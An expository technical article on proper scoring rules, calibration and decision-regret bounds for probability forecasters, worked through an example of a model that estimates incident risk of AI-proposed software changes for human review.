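# Proper scoring rules as training losses for AI forecasters, and whether their guarantees carry over to decisions

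## What are proper scoring rules, calibration and decision thresholds?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what then happens. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the rule computes a score from that forecast and whether it rained. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives them a worse expected score. Meteorologists introduced such rules in 1950 to check weather forecasts. Developers of machine learning systems now also use them as training losses, the quantities that training reduces. People and other programs then act on the trained models' risk estimates.

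Most of the arithmetic uses one example, in which an AI agent proposes changes to a company's software and a second system estimates the probability p that each change will cause an incident, such as an outage. The outcome y is 1 if an incident follows and 0 if none does. The true probability, given the forecaster's information, is q. Nobody observes q, since a change either causes an incident or does not. For this reason, Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call the "true distribution" of the data ill-defined. They prefer to speak of a reference distribution, which the analyst chooses and fits to data, though the mathematics is the same under either name.

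### Scoring a forecast

The two most important strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the log loss. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, or (p − y)². The log loss, which machine learning texts usually call cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is −log p if there was an incident and −log(1 − p) if there was none. Lower is better for both. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 1, while the log loss is infinite if the forecaster gave probability zero to something that then occurred.

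Other, more obvious measures fail. The table compares four forecasts for a change with a true incident probability of 0.10. The error rate is one minus accuracy, the share of wrong predictions when a forecast above 0.5 is treated as predicting an incident. The absolute error is the distance between p and y.

| Forecast p | Expected error rate | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
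|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.1000 | infinite |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.0936 | 0.359 |
| 0.10 (true) | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.1300 | 0.441 |

Accuracy is the same for all four. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class it as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability gets the best expected score but so do many other reports. Absolute error is worse because it rewards misreporting. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected error is q + p(1 − 2q). When q is below one half, this falls as p falls, so the best report is zero. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set the general result as an exercise, which is that absolute error always pushes the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the true probability.

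For the Brier score, the expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the excess loss from reporting p when the true probability is q. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, which makes the scoring rule strictly proper. The second term comes from the event's randomness, and no forecaster can reduce it.

### From a probability to an action

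The company can now choose whether to have a human review a change. A review costs 1 unit, and an incident from an unreviewed change costs 20. For simplicity, we assume that a review always catches the fault. Skipping the review then has an expected cost of 20q, where q is the probability of an incident. Reviewing has the lower expected cost when 20q is greater than 1, that is, when q exceeds 0.05. This break-even probability is the decision threshold, t.

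The threshold t depends only on the costs. A false alarm costs 1, the cost of reviewing a harmless change. A miss costs 19 more than the review that would have prevented it. In general, t is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of a miss, which here is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. If an incident cost only five times as much as a review, t would be 0.20.

A forecasting error changes the decision only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. If a change's true probability is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.06, the company still correctly reviews the change. A forecast of 0.04 for a change at 0.10 is off by only 0.06, but the change goes through without review, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 1. A forecaster scored by absolute error would report 0 for this second change, which would also let it through without review.

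Meta runs a system of this kind, called RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. One component is a model that scores how likely a change is to cause a production incident, and riskier changes go to human reviewers. The thresholds, however, are percentiles. Changes from trusted AI sources qualify for automatic merging if they are among the least risky 50% of all changes, while changes from other AI sources must be among the least risky 20%.

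The company can't tell from a ranking like this whether a review is worth its cost. The Meta engineers give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 2% of all changes caused incidents, the incident rate would be 12% in the flagged group and about 0.9% in the rest, and at costs of 1 and 20 it would pay to review only the flagged group. If 0.5% of changes caused incidents, the flagged group's rate would be 3%, and reviewing even that group would lose money on average. The ranking could be the same in both cases, so the company needs a probability to compare with t.

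### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in a share p of all the cases given forecast p. For example, one in twenty of the changes given 0.05 should cause an incident. Brom (2026) stresses that calibration describes groups of predictions and carries no information about any single one. The paper, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audits models that choose among options and attach a probability to each.

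The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the forecast and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. In real data, few cases share exactly the same forecast, so analysts sort forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an evaluation of language models as forecasters, uses ten bins. Brom uses fifteen, and warns that the result depends on the binning and is too high when the bins hold few cases.

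*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can also hide errors, because opposite errors inside one bin cancel. Suppose half of the changes get a forecast of 0.02 and have a true rate of 0.08, while the other half get 0.08 and have a true rate of 0.02. With ten equal bins, all the changes fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.05, so the measured ECE is zero. But the company reviews the wrong half, at an average cost of 1.30 per change, compared with 1 for reviewing every change.

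A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, even when the calibration isn't an artifact of binning. Suppose a company has 1,000 changes, of which 900 are routine, each with a 0.01 probability of causing an incident, and 100 are risky, each with a probability of 0.21. Without review, about 30 incidents will follow, a base rate of 0.03. Three forecasters assess these changes, and the company reviews any change with a forecast above 0.05.

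| Forecaster | Forecast, routine changes | Forecast, risky changes | ECE | Expected Brier score | Expected cost per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0291 | 600 |
| Gives the true probabilities | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0255 | 280 |
| Exaggerates the risk | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.0264 | 280 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives the company no reason to treat one change differently from another. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. It lacks sharpness, which is Gneiting and Raftery's term for the concentration of forecasts near 0 and 1. A sharp forecast can still be bad, because anyone can state extreme probabilities without evidence. The company needs informative forecasts, which differ between changes because the risks differ. The Brier score reflects both calibration and information, while ECE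 reflects only calibration.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude from examples like these that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful probabilities. They would use calibration measures only to diagnose a system during development, and proper scores to judge it. The table supports their conclusion, though the third forecaster is partly lucky because both of its exaggerated numbers happen to fall on the right side of 0.05. If an incident cost only four times as much as a review, the threshold would be 0.25, and the forecast of 0.30 would trigger a hundred reviews that cost more than they save. But Ferrer and Ramos also note that someone who sees only a calibrated forecast cannot do better than take it at face value.

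### Three uses of the same formula

A scoring rule can be used to elicit a person's beliefs, evaluate forecasts, or train a model, and the meaning of "true" in "true probability" depends on the use.

In elicitation, q is the expert's own belief. An expert who is paid by a strictly proper rule and cares only about the expected payment does best to report q. That makes the report honest, but q may still be quite wrong.

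To evaluate competing forecasters, an analyst scores their forecasts of the same events against the outcomes and prefers the forecaster with the lowest average loss. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. They add that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

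In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its average loss on past cases is low. The forecasts are a product of this adjustment, not reports of a belief the model already had. With the log loss, this is maximum likelihood estimation. Some developers also use proper scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs. According to Brom, the code of Laya, an open-weight decision model, combines cross-entropy with a reward made from the logarithmic, spherical and ranked probability scores, which are all strictly proper.

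### Origins

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a squared-error score to stop weather forecasters from "hedging", or issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of what they expected. The paper's ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19, on a scale that ran from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 because it added the errors for rain and for no rain. A constant forecast of 0.3, matching the three wet days in ten, would have scored 0.42. Brier also compared forecasts with frequencies in a longer series and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.8 or more, it rained about half the time. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept of propriety, in 1956, and Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968.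 In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability and characterised them with convex functions. Carvalho (2016), in *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, studied 201 articles published up to 2015 and found that the most common areas of application were weather and climate, prediction markets, psychology and energy.

### The guarantee and the objection to it

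One argument that a strictly proper training loss protects people who act on the model's forecasts is that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, and true probabilities serve every decision maker, whatever their costs. A change with a forecast of 0.10 should go to review in a company with a threshold of 0.05 and straight through in one with a threshold of 0.20. Both companies can choose the right action from the same forecast, and the developer doesn't need to know either company's costs. Ferrer and Ramos further support this argument by constructing proper scores as the cost of the best decisions someone could make by trusting the forecast, so a better expected score means better decisions for the mix of costs that the score represents. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models, Roitman (2026) accordingly lists proper scoring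 rules among the training techniques that achieve calibration, but advises developers to check calibration after training and in deployment.

The other answer is that no trained model reaches this optimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that the theorem concerns the minimum over all possible predictors, whereas developers search a restricted family of models with algorithms that find approximate minima. They say it is folklore that minimising a proper loss within such a family must yield calibrated forecasts, and that this is false in general. Brom likewise says of decision models that propriety describes the training objective and guarantees nothing about the trained model.

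Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorem, but they disagree about the consequences when forecasts fall short of the optimum. A model that gives 0.04 to changes with a true probability of 0.10 has an excess Brier loss of 0.0036 on each of them. Few developers would notice that in a training log, but the company in the example pays double on every such change.

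## What does strict propriety prove?

Each proper loss for a yes-or-no event is determined by a single curve. The curve's shape makes honest forecasts optimal, and it also determines how heavily the loss penalizes each error and which decision makers that error harms.

### Savage's characterisation

Let ℓ(1, p) be the loss of a forecast p when an incident happens, and ℓ(0, p) the loss when none does. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

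L(q, p) = qℓ(1, p) + (1 − q)ℓ(0, p).

For each fixed forecast p, the expected loss is a straight line in q, running from ℓ(0, p) at q = 0 to ℓ(1, p) at q = 1. Let H(q) = L(q, q) be the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the true probability q. Statisticians call H the entropy or the Bayes risk of the loss. For the Brier score, H(q) is q(1 − q), the part of the score that no forecaster can reduce.

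Savage showed in 1971 that a loss is proper exactly when H is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, and the line for each forecast p is a tangent to H at q = p. The loss is strictly proper exactly when H is also strictly concave, meaning that it has no straight stretches. The result assumes that the loss is finite, except possibly when the forecaster gave probability zero to what happened.

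Suppose there are two outcomes and the loss is proper. The expected loss from forecasting p is a straight line in q, the true probability. The honest forecast has the lowest expected loss at every q, so H(q) is the height of the lowest line there. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, so H is concave. The line for p touches H at q = p and never passes below it, so it is a tangent.

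For the other direction, take any concave curve H with slope H′, draw its tangent at each p, and read the two losses off the tangent's ends:

ℓ(1, p) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and ℓ(0, p) = H(p) − pH′(p).

The expected loss of the forecast p is the height of this tangent at q:

L(q, p) = H(p) + (q − p)H′(p).

A tangent to a concave curve never goes below the curve, so no forecast has an expected loss below H(q), and the forecast p = q has exactly that loss. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once, and every other forecast has a higher expected loss. On a straight stretch, several forecasts share a tangent and so have the same expected loss.

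A concave H is not enough to make a loss proper. For the absolute error, H(q) is 2q(1 − q), which is strictly concave, but the lines are not tangent to it. The line for a forecast of 0 has height q, so at q = 0.10 it is at 0.10, below the curve at 0.18. This is why a forecast of 0 scored better than the true probability. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, checked the other powers of the error and found that only the square is proper. Under the cubed error, for example, the best forecast for a change with a true probability of 0.10 is 0.25.

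The theorem also holds for more than two outcomes, where H becomes a concave surface. In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2024) prove it for any finite number of outcomes.

### The excess loss is a Bregman divergence

The excess loss of a forecast is the gap at q between the tangent and the curve:

D(q, p) = H(p) + (q − p)H′(p) − H(q).

Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. They usually define it with a convex function, which here is −H. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p) and H′(p) = 1 − 2p, so the formula gives (q − p)², the excess loss already found.

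For the log loss, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is Shannon's entropy, and H′(p) = log((1 − p)/p). The tangent's height simplifies to −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Subtracting H(q) leaves

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

Exchanging q and p can change these divergences, so they are not distances in the ordinary sense. Forecasting 0.04 for a change whose true probability is 0.10 gives an excess log loss of 0.034, while forecasting 0.10 when the true probability is 0.04 gives 0.025. The excess Brier loss is 0.0036 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that, for two outcomes, squared error is essentially the only symmetric case.

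### Every proper loss is a sum over decision makers

The company that reviews software changes has a threshold of 0.05, and other companies have different thresholds. We can scale each company's costs so that a company with threshold t loses t for a false alarm (the forecast was above t and no incident happens), 1 − t for a miss (the forecast was at or below t and an incident happens), and nothing otherwise.

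Now add up these losses over all thresholds, giving threshold t the weight w(t). If an incident happens, the companies that skipped the review are those with thresholds above p. If none happens, those with thresholds below p paid for a needless review. The totals are

ℓ(1, p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt and ℓ(0, p) = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt.

Every such sum is a proper loss, because the true probability is the best forecast for each company separately. Conversely, every proper loss is a sum of this kind, apart from added constants and some technical conditions. For a smooth H, this follows from differentiating the two formulas for the tangent's ends. The derivative is (1 − p)H″(p) for ℓ(1, p) and −pH″(p) for ℓ(0, p), so the weight is w(t) = −H″(t), the curvature of H.

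A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, since the integrals are then (1 − p)² and p². The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log loss. In the first integral, 1 − t cancels, leaving the integral of 1/t from p to 1, which is −log p. The second integral likewise becomes −log(1 − p). Painsky and Wornell (2018) list the same two weights in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*. Buja and colleagues use a weight of 1 for the Brier score, which only halves the loss.

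This representation came out of educational testing. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied strictly proper scoring of students' stated probabilities. *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proved a more general version, which also allows all the weight to be on a few individual thresholds. The error rate, for example, has all its weight at 0.5, so it reflects only the interests of people with that threshold. A loss is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

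### Who pays for a forecasting error

For a company with threshold t, skipping the review has an expected cost of q(1 − t), and reviewing has an expected cost of (1 − q)t. The difference is q − t, so the wrong choice costs |q − t| more than the right one. The company makes the wrong choice only if its threshold lies between the forecast and the truth. Adding up over all companies gives the excess loss:

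D(q, p) = ∫ |q − t| w(t) dt, over the thresholds t between p and q.

Buja and colleagues derive this formula, and so does *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), a paper for philosophers who use proper scores to measure the accuracy of beliefs. A forecasting error therefore harms only decision makers whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability. The harm is greatest for those with thresholds near the forecast and almost zero for those with thresholds near the true probability, for whom the two actions are about equally good.

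A forecast of 0.04 for a change whose true probability is 0.10 leads to the wrong decision at companies with thresholds between 0.04 and 0.10. The company with a threshold of 0.05 loses 0.05, or 1 unit once its costs are scaled back up by 20. Most other companies lose nothing, so the Brier score, which weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, rises by only 0.0036.

The next table compares this forecast with one of 0.17, which is too high.

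| Forecast (truth 0.10) | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss | Decision regret at t = 0.05 | Decision regret at t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0036 | 0.0335 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.0049 | 0.0198 | 0 | 0.05 |

The forecast of 0.04 gets the better Brier score, and the forecast of 0.17 gets the better log loss. Both scores are strictly proper, but they rank the forecasts differently because they give different weights to the two companies' thresholds. The Brier score gives both thresholds a weight of 2, while the log loss gives about 21 to the 0.05 threshold and about 8 to the 0.15 threshold.

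Strictly proper losses all agree on which of two forecasts for a single event is better when both are too low or both are too high. If q is the true probability and p is the forecast, the derivative of the expected loss L(q, p) with respect to p is (p − q)w(p), which is never positive when p is below q and never negative when p is above it. Moving a forecast towards the truth, without passing it, therefore never raises the expected loss, and lowers it if the loss is strictly proper. For example, if the true probability for a change is 0.10, a forecast of 0.06 is better than 0.04 under any strictly proper loss.

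### The Beta family

A developer can also start from the weights and derive the loss. Buja and colleagues propose weights of the form

w(t) = tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹,

named the Beta family after the probability distribution with the same formula. The two parameters α and β control how much weight goes to thresholds near 0 and near 1.

| α and β | Loss | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|---|
| both −1/2 | boosting loss | even more extreme than the log loss |
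| both 0 | log loss | mostly near 0 and 1 |
| both 1 | Brier score, up to a factor of 2 | evenly spread |
| both very large and equal | error rate, after rescaling | almost entirely at 0.5 |

Boosting combines many simple classifiers into an accurate one. Buja and colleagues show that its usual training loss becomes a scoring rule when the classifier's output is converted to a probability.

Unequal parameters shift the weight to one side. If both are large, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β). With α = 20 and β = 380, it centres on 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the loss mostly measures how well the forecasts serve companies like the one in the example. Buja and colleagues call this "tailoring". The tailored loss is still strictly proper, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted model it would lead to the same forecasts as the log loss. Tailoring can therefore help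 only when the model's forecasts differ from the true probabilities.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The excess loss depends on q, which nobody observes. With many forecasts, an analyst can instead compare each forecast probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy used this comparison to split the Brier score into three parts.

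Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group k holds a share nₖ of the cases, has the forecast pₖ, and has an observed frequency oₖ. The overall frequency is o. By the same algebra as for a single event, the average Brier score within a group is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The average of the second term over the groups equals o(1 − o) minus the variance of the frequencies oₖ. So the average Brier score is

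Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so it is best at zero, despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how much the event's frequency differs between groups, and more resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the event's overall frequency.

Applied to the three forecasters who assessed 900 routine and 100 risky changes, the split gives these expected values:

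| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 |
| Gives the true probabilities | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0291 | 0.0255 |
| Exaggerates the risk | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.0291 | 0.0264 |

The forecaster who exaggerates has full resolution, because the forecasts perfectly separate routine changes from risky ones. Recalibrating them, by replacing 0.02 with 0.01 and 0.30 with 0.21, would lower the score to 0.0255. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines reliability as the improvement from recalibrating the forecasts, and resolution as the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the base rate. Recalibration would not help the base-rate forecaster. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but cannot improve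 resolution.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score. Bregman divergences replace the squared differences, so reliability is the average of D(oₖ, pₖ), resolution is the average of D(oₖ, o), and uncertainty is H(o). Under the log loss, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which is the amount of information one carries about the other.

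### What the theorem covers, and what it leaves out

A trained model makes forecasts for many different inputs, such as descriptions of software changes. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem for this case. A loss is strictly proper exactly when the average expected loss is lowest only for the forecaster that gives every input its true probability, apart from inputs that practically never occur. The comparison includes every function from inputs to probabilities, except some that are too irregular for an average to exist.

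The "true" probability here is the probability given the input. If the description of a change doesn't show whether it is routine or risky, that probability is 0.03 for every change, and a forecaster minimizes the strictly proper loss by always predicting this base rate.

The theorem is also silent about four things that matter in practice.

Strict propriety concerns expected loss, but training reduces the average loss on a finite sample of past cases. If each of 1,000 past changes has a unique description, a model can memorise which 30 caused incidents, forecast 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and reach zero loss on that sample. Its forecasts for new changes could still be worthless. Small samples also mislead analysts who use Murphy's split, which groups cases by forecast. If every forecast is unique, each group holds one case and its incident frequency is 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty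 and recalibration appears to give a perfect score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split, when estimated from a sample, generally overstates how much recalibration would improve the score.

Suppose a model is restricted to giving risky changes exactly three times the probability of routine ones, although the true ratio is 21. Minimising the Brier score gives forecasts of 0.04 for routine changes and 0.12 for risky ones, while minimising the log loss gives about 0.026 and 0.077. Neither pair is calibrated. With either pair, a company with a threshold of 0.05 would correctly review only the risky changes, but a company with a threshold of 0.15 would wrongly review nothing. Forecasts of 0.06 and 0.18 would suit the second company but make the first review everything. No model with this restriction can serve both, because the first company needs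 a forecast of at most 0.05 for routine changes, while the second needs one above 0.15 for risky changes and therefore above 0.05 for routine ones. More generally, Buja and colleagues state that the lowest loss one restricted model can reach is at least the weighted sum of the lowest losses that separate models, one for each threshold, could reach.

The theorem identifies the minimum but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Many models compute an unbounded number and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Buja and colleagues show that a loss from the Beta family is a convex function of that number only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0. A convex function has no false minima where training could get stuck. The log loss meets this condition, but the Brier score does not. If a model gives 0.001 to an event with a true probability of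 0.9, the slope that training uses to correct the error is about 500 times smaller under the Brier score than under the log loss.

**Forecasts that affect outcomes.** The proof holds the true probability q fixed while the forecast p varies. Suppose that a change has a 0.21 probability of causing an incident without review, that the company reviews any change with a forecast above 0.05, and that review always prevents the incident. A forecast of 0.21 triggers a review, no incident follows, and the Brier score is 0.0441. A forecast of 0.051 also triggers a review but scores 0.0026, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The best score therefore comes from a forecast just above the threshold. There is no single true probability to report, because the probability of an incident is 0.21 if the forecast is at most 0.05 and zero if it is higher.

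## How tightly does a small excess loss limit bad decisions?

When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, its excess loss limits its decision regret. This limit holds at every decision threshold, so a developer can rely on it without knowing who will use the forecasts. It is the strongest mathematical reason to expect that training with a proper loss will lead to good decisions. However, the limit is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so a small excess loss can allow a much larger regret. For example, an excess Brier loss of 0.0001 allows a regret of up to 0.01.

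### The bound in two steps

With costs scaled as before, so that a false alarm and a miss together cost 1, a company loses |q − t| if its threshold t lies between the forecast p and the true probability q, and nothing otherwise. A threshold between p and q is no further from q than p is, so in every case

decision regret ≤ |q − p|.

The other step limits |q − p| by the excess loss. For the Brier score this is immediate, because the excess loss is (q − p)². For the log loss, we can use the threshold weights from the previous section. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is never below 4, and the excess loss is the integral of |q − t| times the weight between p and q. The excess log loss is therefore at least 4 × (q − p)²/2 = 2(q − p)², a result known as Pinsker's inequality. This gives

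|q − p| = √(excess Brier loss) and |q − p| ≤ √(excess log loss / 2).

The same bound holds for averages over many forecasts. By Jensen's inequality, the average of |q − p| is at most the square root of the average of (q − p)². The average regret is therefore at most the square root of the average excess Brier loss, and also at most the square root of half the average excess log loss. To convert these bounds to a company's own units, we multiply by the sum of its costs for a false alarm and a miss, which is 1 + 19 = 20 in the review example.

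The table applies the Brier bound to two of the forecasters who assessed 900 routine and 100 risky changes. The last three columns are in cost units per change.

| Forecaster | Average excess Brier loss | Actual regret | 20 × average forecasting error | Brier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.0036 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Exaggerates the risk | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

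The best policy costs 0.28 per change, and reviewing everything costs 1. A bound of 1.2 allows a total cost of 1.48, so it doesn't guarantee that the base-rate forecaster is better than no forecaster. For the forecaster that exaggerates, the bound of 0.6 guarantees a cost of at most 0.88, slightly better than reviewing everything.

### A small excess loss with a costly mistake

Now consider two single forecasts at the company with a threshold of 0.05.

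| | True probability 0.10, forecast 0.03 | True probability 0.50, forecast 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier loss | 0.0049 | 0.09 |
| Excess log loss | 0.053 | 0.223 |
| Regret bound from Brier | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Regret bound from log loss | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Actual regret | 1 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.03 has an excess Brier loss 18 times smaller than that of the forecast of 0.80. But it leads to the wrong action, while the forecast of 0.80 leads to the right one despite being badly wrong. The excess loss therefore caps the regret of each forecast, but it can't be used to tell which forecast is better for this company.

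The ranking is right for the average company if thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With each company's costs scaled to add up to 1, the average regret is then exactly half the excess Brier loss, or about 0.002 for the forecast of 0.03 and 0.045 for the forecast of 0.80. The square root appears only in the worst-case regret for a single company.

The worst case is a forecast right at the threshold. If the true probability is 0.10 and the forecast is 0.05, the company skips the review and again loses 1 unit. The excess Brier loss is 0.0025, so the bound is also 1. Among the forecasts that lead to the wrong action, the one at the threshold is closest to the truth, so it has the smallest excess loss. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, extend this reasoning to other proper losses, which gives the best possible bound for each loss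 and threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the log loss bound for the forecast of 0.03 falls from 3.3 under Pinsker's inequality to about 1.7. Pinsker's inequality is looser because it uses the log loss's smallest weight, 4, although the weight at 0.05 is about 21.

### From error rates to arbitrary costs

The first bounds of this kind concerned the error rate, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors on past data is usually computationally intractable, so developers minimise a convex loss instead. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, proved that if the expected convex loss is close to its minimum, the error rate is too. For the log loss, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. With an excess log loss of 0.02, the error rate could therefore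 be up to 20 percentage points above the minimum.

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) found the best possible bound on the excess error rate for each loss in a broad family. They also showed that the bound is useful if and only if predicting the less likely outcome always gives an expected loss above the minimum. They call such losses "classification-calibrated", which is a different property from the calibration of forecasts.

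A loss can meet this condition without being proper. One example is the hinge loss, which developers use to train support vector machine classifiers. Zhang's formulas imply that the excess error rate is at most the excess hinge loss, with no square root. But a model that minimises the hinge loss learns only whether the probability is above or below 0.5, which is not enough for a company with a threshold of 0.05.

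Strictly proper losses can limit decision regret at every threshold, and *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) identifies the property that produces the square-root bound. A loss is λ-strongly proper if its excess is at least (λ/2)(q − p)² for every forecast q and true probability p. Decision regret is then at most √(2 × excess loss / λ). When H, the curve of the lowest expected losses, is smooth, strong properness means that every threshold has a weight of at least λ. The constant λ is 2 for the Brier score, 4 for the log loss and 1 for the spherical score. A larger λ does not make a loss better, because doubling any loss doubles both λ and the excess.

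Agarwal used the property to study ranking. The ranking error is the probability that, given one randomly chosen change that caused an incident and one that did not, the model gives the harmless change the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Agarwal's bound on the excess ranking error is the bound above divided by o(1 − o), where o is the base rate. This bound can be very loose for rare events. The forecaster who exaggerates ranks the changes perfectly, but at a base rate of 0.03 the bound is 0.03/0.0291, or about 1.03, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

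In *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018) emphasise that a single bound holds for all costs of false alarms and misses, because the costs affect only the threshold. They extend the result to other measures, such as the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged changes that cause incidents with the share of incident-causing changes that the model flags. For the most common version of the F-measure, the constant in the bound is 2 divided by the base rate, or about 67 when 3% of changes cause incidents.

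A small excess log loss also limits the excess of many other losses. Painsky and Wornell proved that, up to a constant, excess log loss is an upper bound on the excess of every smooth, convex, strictly proper loss that gives no penalty to a correct and certain forecast. A small excess Brier loss, however, doesn't limit the excess log loss. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is 0, the excess Brier loss is only 0.0001, while the excess log loss is infinite.

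### Why strict propriety matters, and why the square root remains

In 2023 Han Bao unified the bounds for these tasks, for yes-or-no events, by bounding the distance between the forecast and the true probability. Bao and Takatsu extended the theory to any finite number of outcomes and answered two questions about it.

A proper loss provably gives a non-vacuous bound, meaning that the forecast must approach the true probability as the excess loss approaches zero, if and only if the loss is strictly proper.

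For a yes-or-no event, the proof is geometric. A chord joins the points on the concave curve H at p and q, and a tangent touches the curve at p. The two lines meet at p, and at q the tangent is above the chord by exactly the excess loss. Both lines are straight, so halfway between p and q the tangent is above the chord by half the excess loss. The curve lies between the two lines, so at the midpoint it is above the chord by at most half the excess loss.

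If H is strictly concave, this gap is positive whenever the two probabilities differ, and it stays above some positive number for all pairs at least a given distance apart. So if the excess loss is small enough, p must be close to q. If part of H is straight, as it is for the error rate, a wrong forecast can have no excess loss. For example, when the true probability is 0.10, a forecast of 0.40 has no excess error, but it leads a company with a threshold of 0.20 to pay for a needless review.

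A strictly proper loss may still give a weak bound. In the Beta family from the previous section, setting α and β to 3 gives the weight t²(1 − t)², which vanishes at 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0 and p is small, the excess loss is about p⁴/4. Halving the forecasting error divides this excess loss by about 16, compared with 4 for the Brier score. Because the error is proportional to the fourth root of the excess loss, it can be large even when the excess loss is tiny.

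Bao and Takatsu proved that no loss in a broad class of strictly proper losses improves on the square-root rate. The class includes all strongly proper losses whose H is continuous. It also includes others for which the smallest midpoint gap, divided by the squared distance between the two probabilities, varies continuously and approaches a limit as the distance shrinks.

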